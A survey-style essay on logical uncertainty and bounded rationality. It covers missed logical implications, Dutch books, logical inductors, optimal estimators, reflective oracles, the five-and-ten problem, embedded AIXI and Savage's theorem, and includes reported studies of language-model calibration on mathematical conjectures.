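Elga and Rayo's simple model is still rather demanding. In an example they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player wonders whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. If her credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts, the model requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be 16/52, even if she hasn't done the sum. A realistic standard of what is obvious would vary from person to person, and Elga and Rayo expect it to be too messy for a concise formula.

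### Reading missed implications from bets

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin start from an agent's bets and work out which implications it perceives. When a statement A implies a statement B, they count the agent as understanding this if at least one model of its beliefs, with ordinary probabilities, makes B true wherever A is. They prove that such a model exists exactly when the agent likes a bet on B at least as much as an equal bet on A, so an agent that prefers the bet on A has missed the implication.

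Someone with a credence of 0.1 that the digit of pi is a 7 would rather bet on 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic implies that it is, so she prefers a bet on A (1 + 1 = 2) to a bet on B (the digit is a 7), even though A implies B. If the digit is not a 7, the claim that it is implies every falsehood, including 1 + 1 = 3, yet she would rather bet on the digit than on 1 + 1 = 3. The method detects her ignorance in both cases. But it assumes that agents know an implication unless their preferences show otherwise, so a person with a credence of 0.3 in A and 0.6 in B passes even if it has never occurred to her that they are related.

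A preference that looks illogical can also come from a misunderstanding rather than bad logic. A person who would rather bet that some water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling may be thinking in Fahrenheit. To separate these explanations, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin write the background assumptions as a theory. They prove that if an agent respects all purely logical implications, there is a single largest part of the theory whose implications the agent also respects.

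They apply this to an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. A subject and two computers vote on whether a hidden ball is red or blue, and the subject wins $2 if the majority is right. The computers can see the ball, and both vote red if it is red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a certain probability and otherwise votes red. The subject's vote therefore matters only when the ball is blue, so she can never do worse by voting blue. After 40 rounds, 80 percent of subjects were still voting red more than 15 percent of the time. A subject who thinks the ball is probably red when her vote matters cannot have understood all the rules. But her credences may be coherent if she has grasped that the ball is either red or blue and missed what the computers' behaviour implies.

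### Whether omniscience is an ideal

We can describe an agent's logical ignorance without deciding whether it makes the agent less rational. In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen defends coherence as an ideal that people approximate to varying degrees. He doesn't consider it a problem that nobody can reach this ideal, because evaluating a belief is different from ordering someone to have a better one. Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that ideal standards of rationality require logical omniscience, although ordinary standards do not. He holds that everyone has conclusive justification for believing each logical truth, even when their limits prevent them from using it.

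The Dutch book argument seems to support them. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7. A bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit at the agent's own price by buying a bet on 7 from the agent if the digit is a 7, and selling the agent one if it is not.

But the bookmaker has to know the digit to choose which side to take, whereas a bookmaker can profit from a walker with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain without knowing anything about the weather. A bookmaker who knew tomorrow's weather could beat even a coherent walker, and we would not call the walker irrational for losing. If we allow only bookmakers who know no more logic than the agent, the argument supports at most Hacking's weaker version of coherence. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, discusses similar financial models, in which the traders looking for a guaranteed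 profit have limited computational resources. Garrabrant and colleagues apply a similar restriction in defining a *logical inductor*, a sequence of credences over logical sentences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit.

Defenders of the ideal can point out that the agent could have worked out the digit by thinking, whereas the walker could not have worked out the weather that way. This difference makes the agent blameworthy only if it had the resources to do the thinking and the answer was worth the effort, which was Savage's original complaint.

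Agents who fall short of the ideal also do badly by imitating it. An ideal agent would ignore Moriarty's note, but if Watson did the same, he would have to guess. Christensen himself described a related difficulty in 2007. Someone who has just proved a theorem knows that she has made mistakes in proofs before, so she would be unwise to bet her house on the theorem for a trivial gain. Yet if the proof is correct, coherence requires her to be certain of the theorem. He took such cases to show that rational ideals can conflict. Omniscience can still be used to measure how far an agent's credences are from the truth, but an agent deciding what to do next needs a different standard.

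### Coherent credences over arithmetic

An agent can approach the ideal of omniscience about the digits of pi by thinking for longer, since a computer can calculate them one after another, but this does not work for arithmetic as a whole.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and three colleagues listed properties that credences over logical sentences should have and proved that some credences have them all. One property, which Gaifman studied in the 1960s, is that the credence that every number has some feature must be the limit of the credences that the first n numbers all have it, as n grows. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Calculation can settle each case, so if the conjecture is true, a coherent agent that accepts the basic axioms of arithmetic is certain of every finite set of cases. By Gaifman's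 condition, it is then certain of the conjecture, whether or not a proof exists. Repeating the argument for more complicated claims makes the agent certain of every truth of arithmetic. No program can compute such credences, or even approximate them with guesses that eventually settle down, because no program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer for every arithmetical sentence.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that a weaker requirement also causes trouble. Suppose a program keeps revising its credences, which settle down to a coherent set, and its credence in every true claim of Goldbach's kind approaches 1. If the twin prime conjecture is false, there is a last pair of primes two apart, and "no pair comes after this one" is a true claim of Goldbach's kind. The program's credence in that claim approaches 1, so its credence in the twin prime conjecture approaches 0.

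If the conjecture is true, we would want its credence to settle at, say, 1 percent or higher. If this happened for every true claim of this form, we could answer "true" whenever the current credence was above half a percent and "false" otherwise, and the answer would eventually be right for every such claim. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so some true claims of this form must end up with a credence below 1 percent. The same argument applies to any other threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues present an algorithm that computes credences for all arithmetical statements and refines them over time. It too must either stay unsure of some true claims of Goldbach's kind or become nearly certain that some other truths are false.

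### Before a proof is found

These results concern credences after unlimited thinking, but agents have to bet much earlier. All the repairs permit a credence of 0.1 that the digit of pi is a 7, but they also permit 0.91, with 0.01 for each of the other nine digits. Elga and Rayo's theory doesn't determine how confident Watson should be in Moriarty's sentence before analysing it, and Garber's physicist could have started with almost any credence that general relativity implies the shift in Mercury's orbit.

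For a digit of pi, the gap is easy to fill, because the ten digits appear about equally often in the trillions that computers have calculated. Goldbach's conjecture is harder. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which seems to be good evidence, but other mathematical patterns have failed after long runs of confirmation. A standard formula overestimates the number of primes below every large number that anyone has checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it eventually underestimates it. Gaifman's condition determines where the credence in a general claim must end up as the cases accumulate, but not how high it should be after any given number of them.

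In the 1990s, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined future papers reporting a very high probability that Goldbach's conjecture is true, along with the price of a complete proof. MacFie argues that such "semi-rigorous" proofs would inherently involve subjectivity. Two mathematicians with the same evidence and computers could publish different probabilities, and none of the repairs would show that either had made a mistake.

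## Whether an agent must have credences about logical facts

The repairs to probability theory differ in the rules they set for credences about logical facts, but they all assume that an agent has such credences. An agent may not need them. Software that creates encryption keys has to find very large prime numbers. It typically picks a random odd number, tries dividing it by 3, 5, 7 and other small primes, and runs a slower test on any number that survives. Whether the number is prime is a logical fact, and the program starts without that information. Nothing in the program represents how likely the number is to be prime, but it still acts well because the quick divisions eliminate most of the composite numbers with little computation.

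Anyone who thinks that general intelligence requires logical credences has to explain why programs like this one are not enough.

### The argument from limits

The usual explanation is that a capable but limited agent needs something like logical credences because its best action often depends on logical facts that it cannot settle in time. By acting anyway, it commits itself to trade-offs that work like betting odds, and odds that ignore patterns the agent could have noticed do worse than odds that use them.

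It is fairly certain that agents in rich environments cannot settle all the relevant logical facts, because physical computation is limited. An agent can sometimes choose an option that works whether or not a particular fact is true, for example by encrypting a file with two unrelated ciphers in case one has a flaw. But this takes extra work, and whether the work is worthwhile depends on how likely a flaw is.

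The comparison with betting odds is a loose one. Suppose a company could replace its cipher for $1 million. Keeping the cipher will cost $20 million if a fast way to break it exists, and nothing otherwise. If the company cares only about its average costs and keeps the cipher, it is acting as though the probability that a fast attack exists were at most 5 percent. That is only an upper bound, and the company may have no opinion about the cipher at all, since it may just replace its ciphers every ten years.

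Its decisions can conflict, however. If the same company pays $2 million for insurance against the $20 million loss, it is acting as though the probability were at least 10 percent. The two decisions together cost $2 million whether or not a fast attack exists, while replacing the cipher would have cost $1 million. The company could have avoided the waste by using one credence for both decisions, or by adding up the cost of the combined plan, which requires no credence.

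Prime numbers illustrate the claim about patterns. About 1 in 115 odd numbers with 100 digits is prime, so a ticket that pays $100 if a random one is prime is worth about 87 cents. Among those not divisible by 3, 5 or 7, about 1 in 52 is prime, and the ticket is worth about $1.90. If a trader buys and sells tickets at 87 cents without checking for these divisors, a rival who checks will buy tickets on the numbers that pass and sell tickets on the rest, and the trader will lose more than 90 cents a ticket on average. The pattern matters even when nobody offers such bets, because software that generates encryption keys would waste time running a slow primality test on multiples of 3 if it skipped the divisions.

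Even if all these steps are right, they show only that the agent needs something like credences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that probability estimates made with limited computation cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them also takes computation. I. J. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities", since they change as the agent thinks. The argument supports dynamic probabilities at most, and may not support even those, because the key-making software exploits the pattern in the primes without estimating anything.

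### Programs and heuristics without credences

A bounded-optimal program, the best that a given machine can run in its environments, may also hold no credences. Russell and Subramanian doubted that such a program would look like an ideal agent with some of the calculations cut short. They believed, but could not prove, that simple designs that would choose ideally if given unlimited time may be poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal programs.

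One reply is that the programmer who wrote the key-making software had the credences that the software lacks. The programmer knew how common primes are and used that knowledge to order the tests. But evolution also produces good rules, and it has no credences. A better reply is that a fixed rule works only while the problems stay much the same. If the software had to find numbers of some other kind, someone would have to devise new quick tests.

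The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple heuristics can do as well as methods that weigh all the evidence. One of these heuristics, take-the-best, judges which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks cues one at a time, from most to least reliable, and stops at the first cue that favours one of them. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested it on 20 real-world data sets. On new cases, it was right 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 68 percent for multiple regression, which weighs all the cues. Take-the-best also used less than a third as many cues.

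These results concern empirical facts, but an agent could use the same method for logical ones. Looking for a factor of a number by dividing by 3, then 5, then 7, and stopping at the first success, is much the same procedure. A general agent, however, needs a way to order the cues. Somebody has to learn how reliable each cue is, and a record of how often a cue has been right is close to a credence, even if the agent keeps only the ranking. An agent that meets many kinds of problem also has to decide which heuristic to trust for each. The case for doing without credences is therefore very strong for a fixed range of tasks but gets weaker as the range grows, unless the agent can learn which heuristics to trust without having credences about anything else.

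### Averages over many problems

Vanessa Kosoy's approach replaces uncertainty about one logical fact with average performance over many problems. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) considers a reasoner with too little computing power to solve a problem exactly. The paper treats the answer as a random variable and defines what its expected value should be using average-case complexity theory, which studies how well fast programs do on problems drawn from a given probability distribution.

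An estimator here is a program that returns a number for each problem. A program is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably lower average squared error.

Suppose each problem is the product of two large random primes, and the question is whether both primes end in the same digit. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the answer is yes a quarter of the time. A program that always returns 0.25 has an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

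The program can do better by looking at the last digit of the product. If both primes end in the same digit, their product must end in 1 or 9, since 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 end in 1, 9, 9 and 1. It can therefore return 0 when the product ends in 3 or 7. The product ends in 1 or 9 half the time, and the answer is then yes in half the cases, so the program should return 0.5. Its average squared error is 0.125. Factoring the product would settle the question, but nobody knows a fast way to do that. If no fast program can do noticeably better, this one is optimal.

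Under this approach, two reasoners with the same distribution and the same limits should give much the same answers. If two optimal estimators often disagreed, a third program could average their answers and have a lower error than either, so neither would be optimal. This agreement removes much of the subjectivity that MacFie saw in probabilities for unproved conjectures.

The estimates also behave rather like credences. A LessWrong post, *optimal predictors and propositional calculus*, combines two yes-or-no questions into a third, whose answer is yes only if both answers are. The estimate for the third question serves as the probability that both answers are yes. Subtraction then gives probabilities for other combinations, and the results are approximately coherent. The post leaves the search for concrete cases to later work.

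MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presents the approach as a different angle on the reasoning that logical inductors model. A logical inductor assigns credences to individual sentences, whereas Kosoy and Appel's estimates depend on where the problems come from. This makes it unclear what estimate to give Goldbach's conjecture, which could belong to a family of conjectures about primes or to a family of conjectures that have survived long computer searches. The proportion of true conjectures may differ between the two. The difficulty is less serious for an agent whose environment supplies a steady stream of similar problems.

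Kosoy's reduction is a good objection to the idea that logical uncertainty needs a special kind of probability, but it does little to weaken the argument from limits, because an optimal estimator still returns a number that works much like a credence.

### Learning what options are worth

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes how an agent can choose well without a credence in any sentence. For each decision in a sequence, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward for every decision.

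The theory makes two demands of the agent. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, so that

(1/T) × Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

has a limit of at most 0 as the number of rounds T grows, where eₜ is the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward it receives. On its own, this demand is very weak, since an agent could meet it by always choosing badly and expecting nothing.

The agent must also treat the hypotheses fairly. It rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times without a reason. But if it goes on rejecting a hypothesis forever, it must test the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends, and the tests must go badly. The record of a hypothesis is

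Σ (rₜ − hₜ)

where hₜ is its promise and the sum runs over the tests so far. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the theory with digits of pi. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment xₜ or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises xₜ. The payment always equals the promised amount, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least xₜ from some point on.

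Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the tests, so the hypothesis's record rises without limit and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of xₜ and a number as close to 0.5 as we like, and since it must not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. It can do this only by betting when xₜ is below 0.5 and taking the sure payment when xₜ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

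The agent makes the right choices without any credence that a given digit is 1. When it takes a sure payment of 0.6, its only estimate is 0.6, and it needs no estimate for the bet it declined.

A computer can run such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. A hypothesis cannot bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so no hypothesis is permanently excluded. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves, and that, except in some trivial cases, an agent cannot meet the standard within the same time limit as its hypotheses.

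In bounded optimality, a designer searches for a good program, whereas this agent does the searching itself. But the theory guarantees good choices only in the long run, and it doesn't account for how a choice affects later decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim to know what odds an agent should give on Goldbach's conjecture today, and they think no theory could determine this.

This is the strongest objection to the argument from limits. The agent notices patterns and uses them, as the argument requires, but its estimates are about what it will receive for the options it takes. These estimates don't have to be consistent with one another in the way that credences in logically related sentences would, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified theory could require that consistency.

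Credences in sentences still have an advantage, because an agent can reuse them. A company with a credence that a fast attack on its cipher exists can use it to decide about replacing the cipher, buying insurance and storing old files, even if it has never faced these decisions. A company that learned only from rewards might need long experience with each decision. But a hypothesis can be any program that runs within the time limit, including one that computes credences in sentences and acts on them. If such programs can promise more reward than their rivals and deliver it, the agent will learn to do as well as they do. The design claim then becomes a claim about which programs succeed in varied environments, and no theorem settles that.

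Theoretical work often uses credences over logical sentences, but this is not much evidence either way. A document on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defends such credences as the simplest formal setting for toy models of limited reasoning, mainly because logicians have already developed so many tools for handling sentences. That is a good reason to study agents with these credences, but not to think that every capable agent has them.

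### A language model's credences about mathematics

Language models can state probabilities for mathematical claims, so researchers can check whether a system that is good at mathematics also has good credences about it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50 percent chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability of success for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 conjectures that had no clear meaning as written or had already been solved.

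The model resolved nine of the remaining 87, or about 10 percent, although its average stated probability of success was 62 percent. If it had bought a ticket for each of the 87 that paid $1 on success, priced at its stated probability, it would have spent about $54 and got back $9. Its average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50 percent every time.

The order of the model's probabilities was more useful than their values. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the model gave the success the higher probability about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75 percent, and only five of the other 70.

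The model probably looked worse calibrated than it is in general because of the problems it chose. Someone who picks only problems that look easy will tend to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. The model was also estimating its own chance of success, which depends on time and effort as well as mathematics, rather than the chance that each conjecture was true. Even so, it resolved several open conjectures while its stated credences were badly wrong, so accurate stated credences do not seem necessary for that kind of skill. The model may have relied on better estimates than the ones it stated, and its useful ranking is some evidence that it had them.

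Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested coherence, which Khaitan and colleagues did not. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they measured the coherence of forecasts about stock returns by finding the most profitable Dutch book against a model's probabilities. They found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical relations. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

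Incoherence of this kind doesn't show how well calibrated a model is. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a predictor that always correctly answers 0 or 1 when asked whether an event will happen, but answers 0.5 when asked whether it will not happen. If the event happens half the time, both kinds of answer are perfectly calibrated, yet each pair adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. A predictor can also be perfectly coherent and give answers unrelated to the truth.

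### Predicting one's own choice

Unlike the argument from limits, a separate argument applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power, because it depends on agents having to reason about themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, picks the first option, and pays 0 otherwise.

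Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 1/2 and another option, which is worth 1 if the agent takes the 1/2 and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the agent is deterministic, knows every logical fact and always takes the better option. If it is going to take the 1/2, it knows that the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it is going to take the other option, it knows that this is worth 0, so it should take the 1/2. Either way, it does the opposite of what it knows it will do, so no such agent can exist. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent, if it faces the problem repeatedly, learns to take the 1/2 almost every time, because the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

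They concede that this problem is extreme and unrealistic, but ordinary competition can have the same structure. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code. If each could predict the other, the first would switch to match and the second would switch to differ, so no pair of choices would be stable. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither finishes. Giving both players a device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts would not help.

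An agent also has trouble containing a complete model of itself. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own full source code, but if the program tries to find out what it will do by running that code, the run includes another run, and so on without end. A computer that stored a full record of its own memory would also have no room for anything else, unless it could compress the record.

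### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can prove facts about its own choice can choose wrongly even in a trivial problem. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* gives a version with two programs, an agent A that returns 5 or 10 and a universe U that returns whatever A returns. Each program can refer to the other's code.

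The agent looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount, it takes the $5. If it finds no such proof, it takes the $10. This seems safe, because the $10 is obviously worth more. But consider the following sentence, which we can call S:

If A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0.

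The agent can prove S as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent will find the proof if it searches for long enough. Because 5 is more than 0, it will return 5.
3. U will then return 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A does not return 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
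6. Löb's theorem states that if a system of logic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. The agent's system can prove step 5, so it can prove S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, and S is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. The mistake is to use S to predict what would happen if the agent took the $10.

A longer search makes things worse, because the agent finds the misleading proof only if it searches for long enough. Looking for short proofs first helps in this simple universe, where it is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. It can fail in a universe that behaves the same way but is harder to predict, because that proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does.

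An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. To work out the value of taking the $10, it might calculate its expected winnings given that it does so. But if it is certain that it will take the $5, the calculation requires dividing by a probability of 0.

An agent that is somewhat uncertain about its own choice avoids the division by 0, but it can still make bad decisions. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the path on the left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. Its probabilities may be coherent, but it can't use them to predict what would happen if it went right while working properly.

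Trying each option occasionally is a better remedy when the agent faces similar choices many times. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory has the same effect. Suppose $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of 1 is then correct in every test, so the agent must learn to take the $10 almost every time. This does not help an agent that makes the choice only once.

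### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the paradox of self-prediction by adding chance. They imagine programs that can toss coins and consult a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a number p. The oracle answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

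A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then return the opposite of the oracle's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would answer 0 and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, which the oracle produces by answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

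An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. If their expected utilities are u₀ and u₁, both between 0 and 1, the agent describes a coin that lands heads with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 if it is 0. When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

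No program can act as a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an anytime algorithm can approach their behaviour, though it cannot in general compute how close it has come. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof of this result.

The player in Matching Pennies can find the probability of heads as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about one value of p after another. It is still uncertain of its own choice because that choice is a chance event, and no amount of thinking can remove this uncertainty. So the argument from self-reference shows that an agent cannot always be certain in advance of what it will do, even with unlimited computing power, but it does not show that this uncertainty has to be logical. The uncertainty would be logical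 if the agent were deterministic and had no source of chance.

### Universal agents inside their own world

AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it is trying to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to place AIXI inside that world. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its actions and observations together, as a single sequence produced by one unknown process. But joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the processes it considers, so its own actions may follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes.

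Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in an environment that repeats each action back as the next observation. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on predicting that the next observation will match the action, although a person would soon notice the pattern. This happens partly because its predicted probabilities can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

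The failure occurs when actions are chosen to cause as much trouble as possible. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well when it chooses its own actions.

They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which consults a reflective oracle and considers environments that can consult the same oracle. It is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so an environment can contain other agents like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a related result, that for a broad class of starting credences there are predictors that can consider universes containing agents that use them.

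Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment. Self-AIXI predicts what it will probably do later and picks the best next action given that prediction, rather than planning every later step. The researchers compare this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's actual behaviour is among the possibilities it considers, but gave no example where this is true. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues prove that reflective oracles provide one.

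Wyeth and Hutter think it reasonable for one agent to use the same oracle to predict itself and its environment, but they find it hard to justify assuming that separate players in a game would all consult the same oracle. They regard reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power as its main weakness. The agent can have consistent beliefs about its own choices, but it never has to decide how much time to spend predicting them.

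## What an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs and goals

Reflective AIXI's beliefs and goals are known because its designers wrote both into its definition. An observer usually has to infer those of a person, an animal or an unfamiliar program from behaviour. In 1954, Leonard Savage set out conditions under which choices alone are enough to infer both. But his method assumes something about goals that choices cannot confirm, and when an agent is limited, the observer also has to tell its goals from its mistakes.

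### Savage's theorem

Savage describes decisions using states, outcomes and acts. A state specifies everything the agent is unsure about, such as whether it will rain. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. The agent ranks all possible acts, including many it will never face. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies seven conditions, the agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. The theorem yields a single set of coherent credences and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

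An observer could infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its choices roughly as follows. A walker chooses between two bets, one that pays $100 if it rains and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is red. If the walker has no preference when 60 of the balls are red, their credence in rain is 0.6. If they would be equally happy with $50 for certain, then $50 has 0.6 times the utility of $100 for them, with the utility of no money set to zero.

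The first step assumes that $100 is worth as much to the walker in the rain as in dry weather. Savage's conditions don't guarantee this. The relevant ones require only that the walker rank outcomes in the same order in every state and prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. A walker who finds every sum of money half as valuable in the rain can satisfy both. So if utility doesn't depend on the state, only Savage's credences fit the walker's choices, but the choices do not establish that utility is independent of the state.

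Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning $1 in the first case and $1 in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the trader considers them equally likely. The trader is therefore also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If instead a yen has the same utility in both cases, and twice as many yen are twice as good, the trader's credence in the first case is 0.6, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. Savage's conditions hold for prizes in either currency, so they don't determine which one the observer should treat as having constant utility. The observer can't treat both that way, because the trader prefers 120 yen to $1 in the first case and $1 to 120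 yen in the second.

The assumption that money is worth the same to an agent however a bet turns out is sometimes false. In a letter to Savage in 1971, the game theorist Robert Aumann imagined a man whose wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because he would have little use for the money without her. An observer who made the assumption would wrongly conclude that he thought her chance of survival was better than even.

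### Trading probability against utility

Suppose Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. For her, carrying an umbrella has utility 6 in the rain and 4 in dry weather, and going without has utility 0 in the rain and 8 in dry weather. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and going without has 4, so she carries it.

Ben's credence in rain is 2/3, but everything that happens in the rain matters half as much to him as it does to Ann. The umbrella is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = 3.33 to him, and going without is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 8 = 2.67. Both values are two thirds of Ann's. The same is true of every other option, including bets on the weather, as long as Ben also values money in the rain half as much as Ann does, so he and Ann always make the same choices.

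Ann and Ben keep making the same choices as they learn. Suppose they both see a red sunset, which they consider half as likely before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' theorem, Ann's credence in rain falls to 1/3 and Ben's to 1/2. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4.67 to Ann and 3.5 to Ben, while going without is worth 5.33 to Ann and 4 to Ben, so both leave it at home.

More generally, we can pick any positive number k(s) for each state s and set

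P′(s) = P(s) × k(s) / N

U′(o, s) = U(o, s) / k(s)

where N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply probability by utility, k(s) cancels, so every expected utility changes by the same factor. Ben's credences come from Ann's with k equal to 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather. The trade cannot reverse the agent's preferences within a state, so Ann and Ben must agree that an umbrella is better in the rain. An observer also can't tell a state that the agent considers impossible from one in which it doesn't care what happens.

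Jessica Taylor uses a general version of this trade in her argument against the orthogonality thesis. She writes the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, but the number she divides by depends on the state, so her version works only if utility can depend on the state too. Making the weather part of the outcome would avoid this problem, because carrying an umbrella in the rain and carrying one in dry weather would be different outcomes, but it conflicts with an assumption of Savage's theorem. The theorem requires acts that lead to the same outcome in every state, and no act leads to carrying an umbrella in the rain when the weather is dry.

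Economists have extended Savage's theory to agents like Ben. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, let utility vary with the state, so choices no longer identify the agent's probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, also represent such preferences with probabilities that are not unique. Because the preferences alone don't select one distribution as the agent's beliefs, they offer a reason from economic theory for selecting one.

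### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news would be that they were true. As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, when A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent must therefore rank "A or B" between A and B. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved the theory's central theorem, uses this condition in *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998) to define the problem the theorem solves.

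This ranking contains more information than choices between acts, and it would distinguish Ann from Ben. Ann would rather learn that she will be carrying an umbrella in the rain than in dry weather, since her utilities are 6 and 4. Ben's are 3 and 4, so he would rather learn that he will be carrying one in dry weather. But neither can choose the weather, so an observer would have to ask them which news they prefer.

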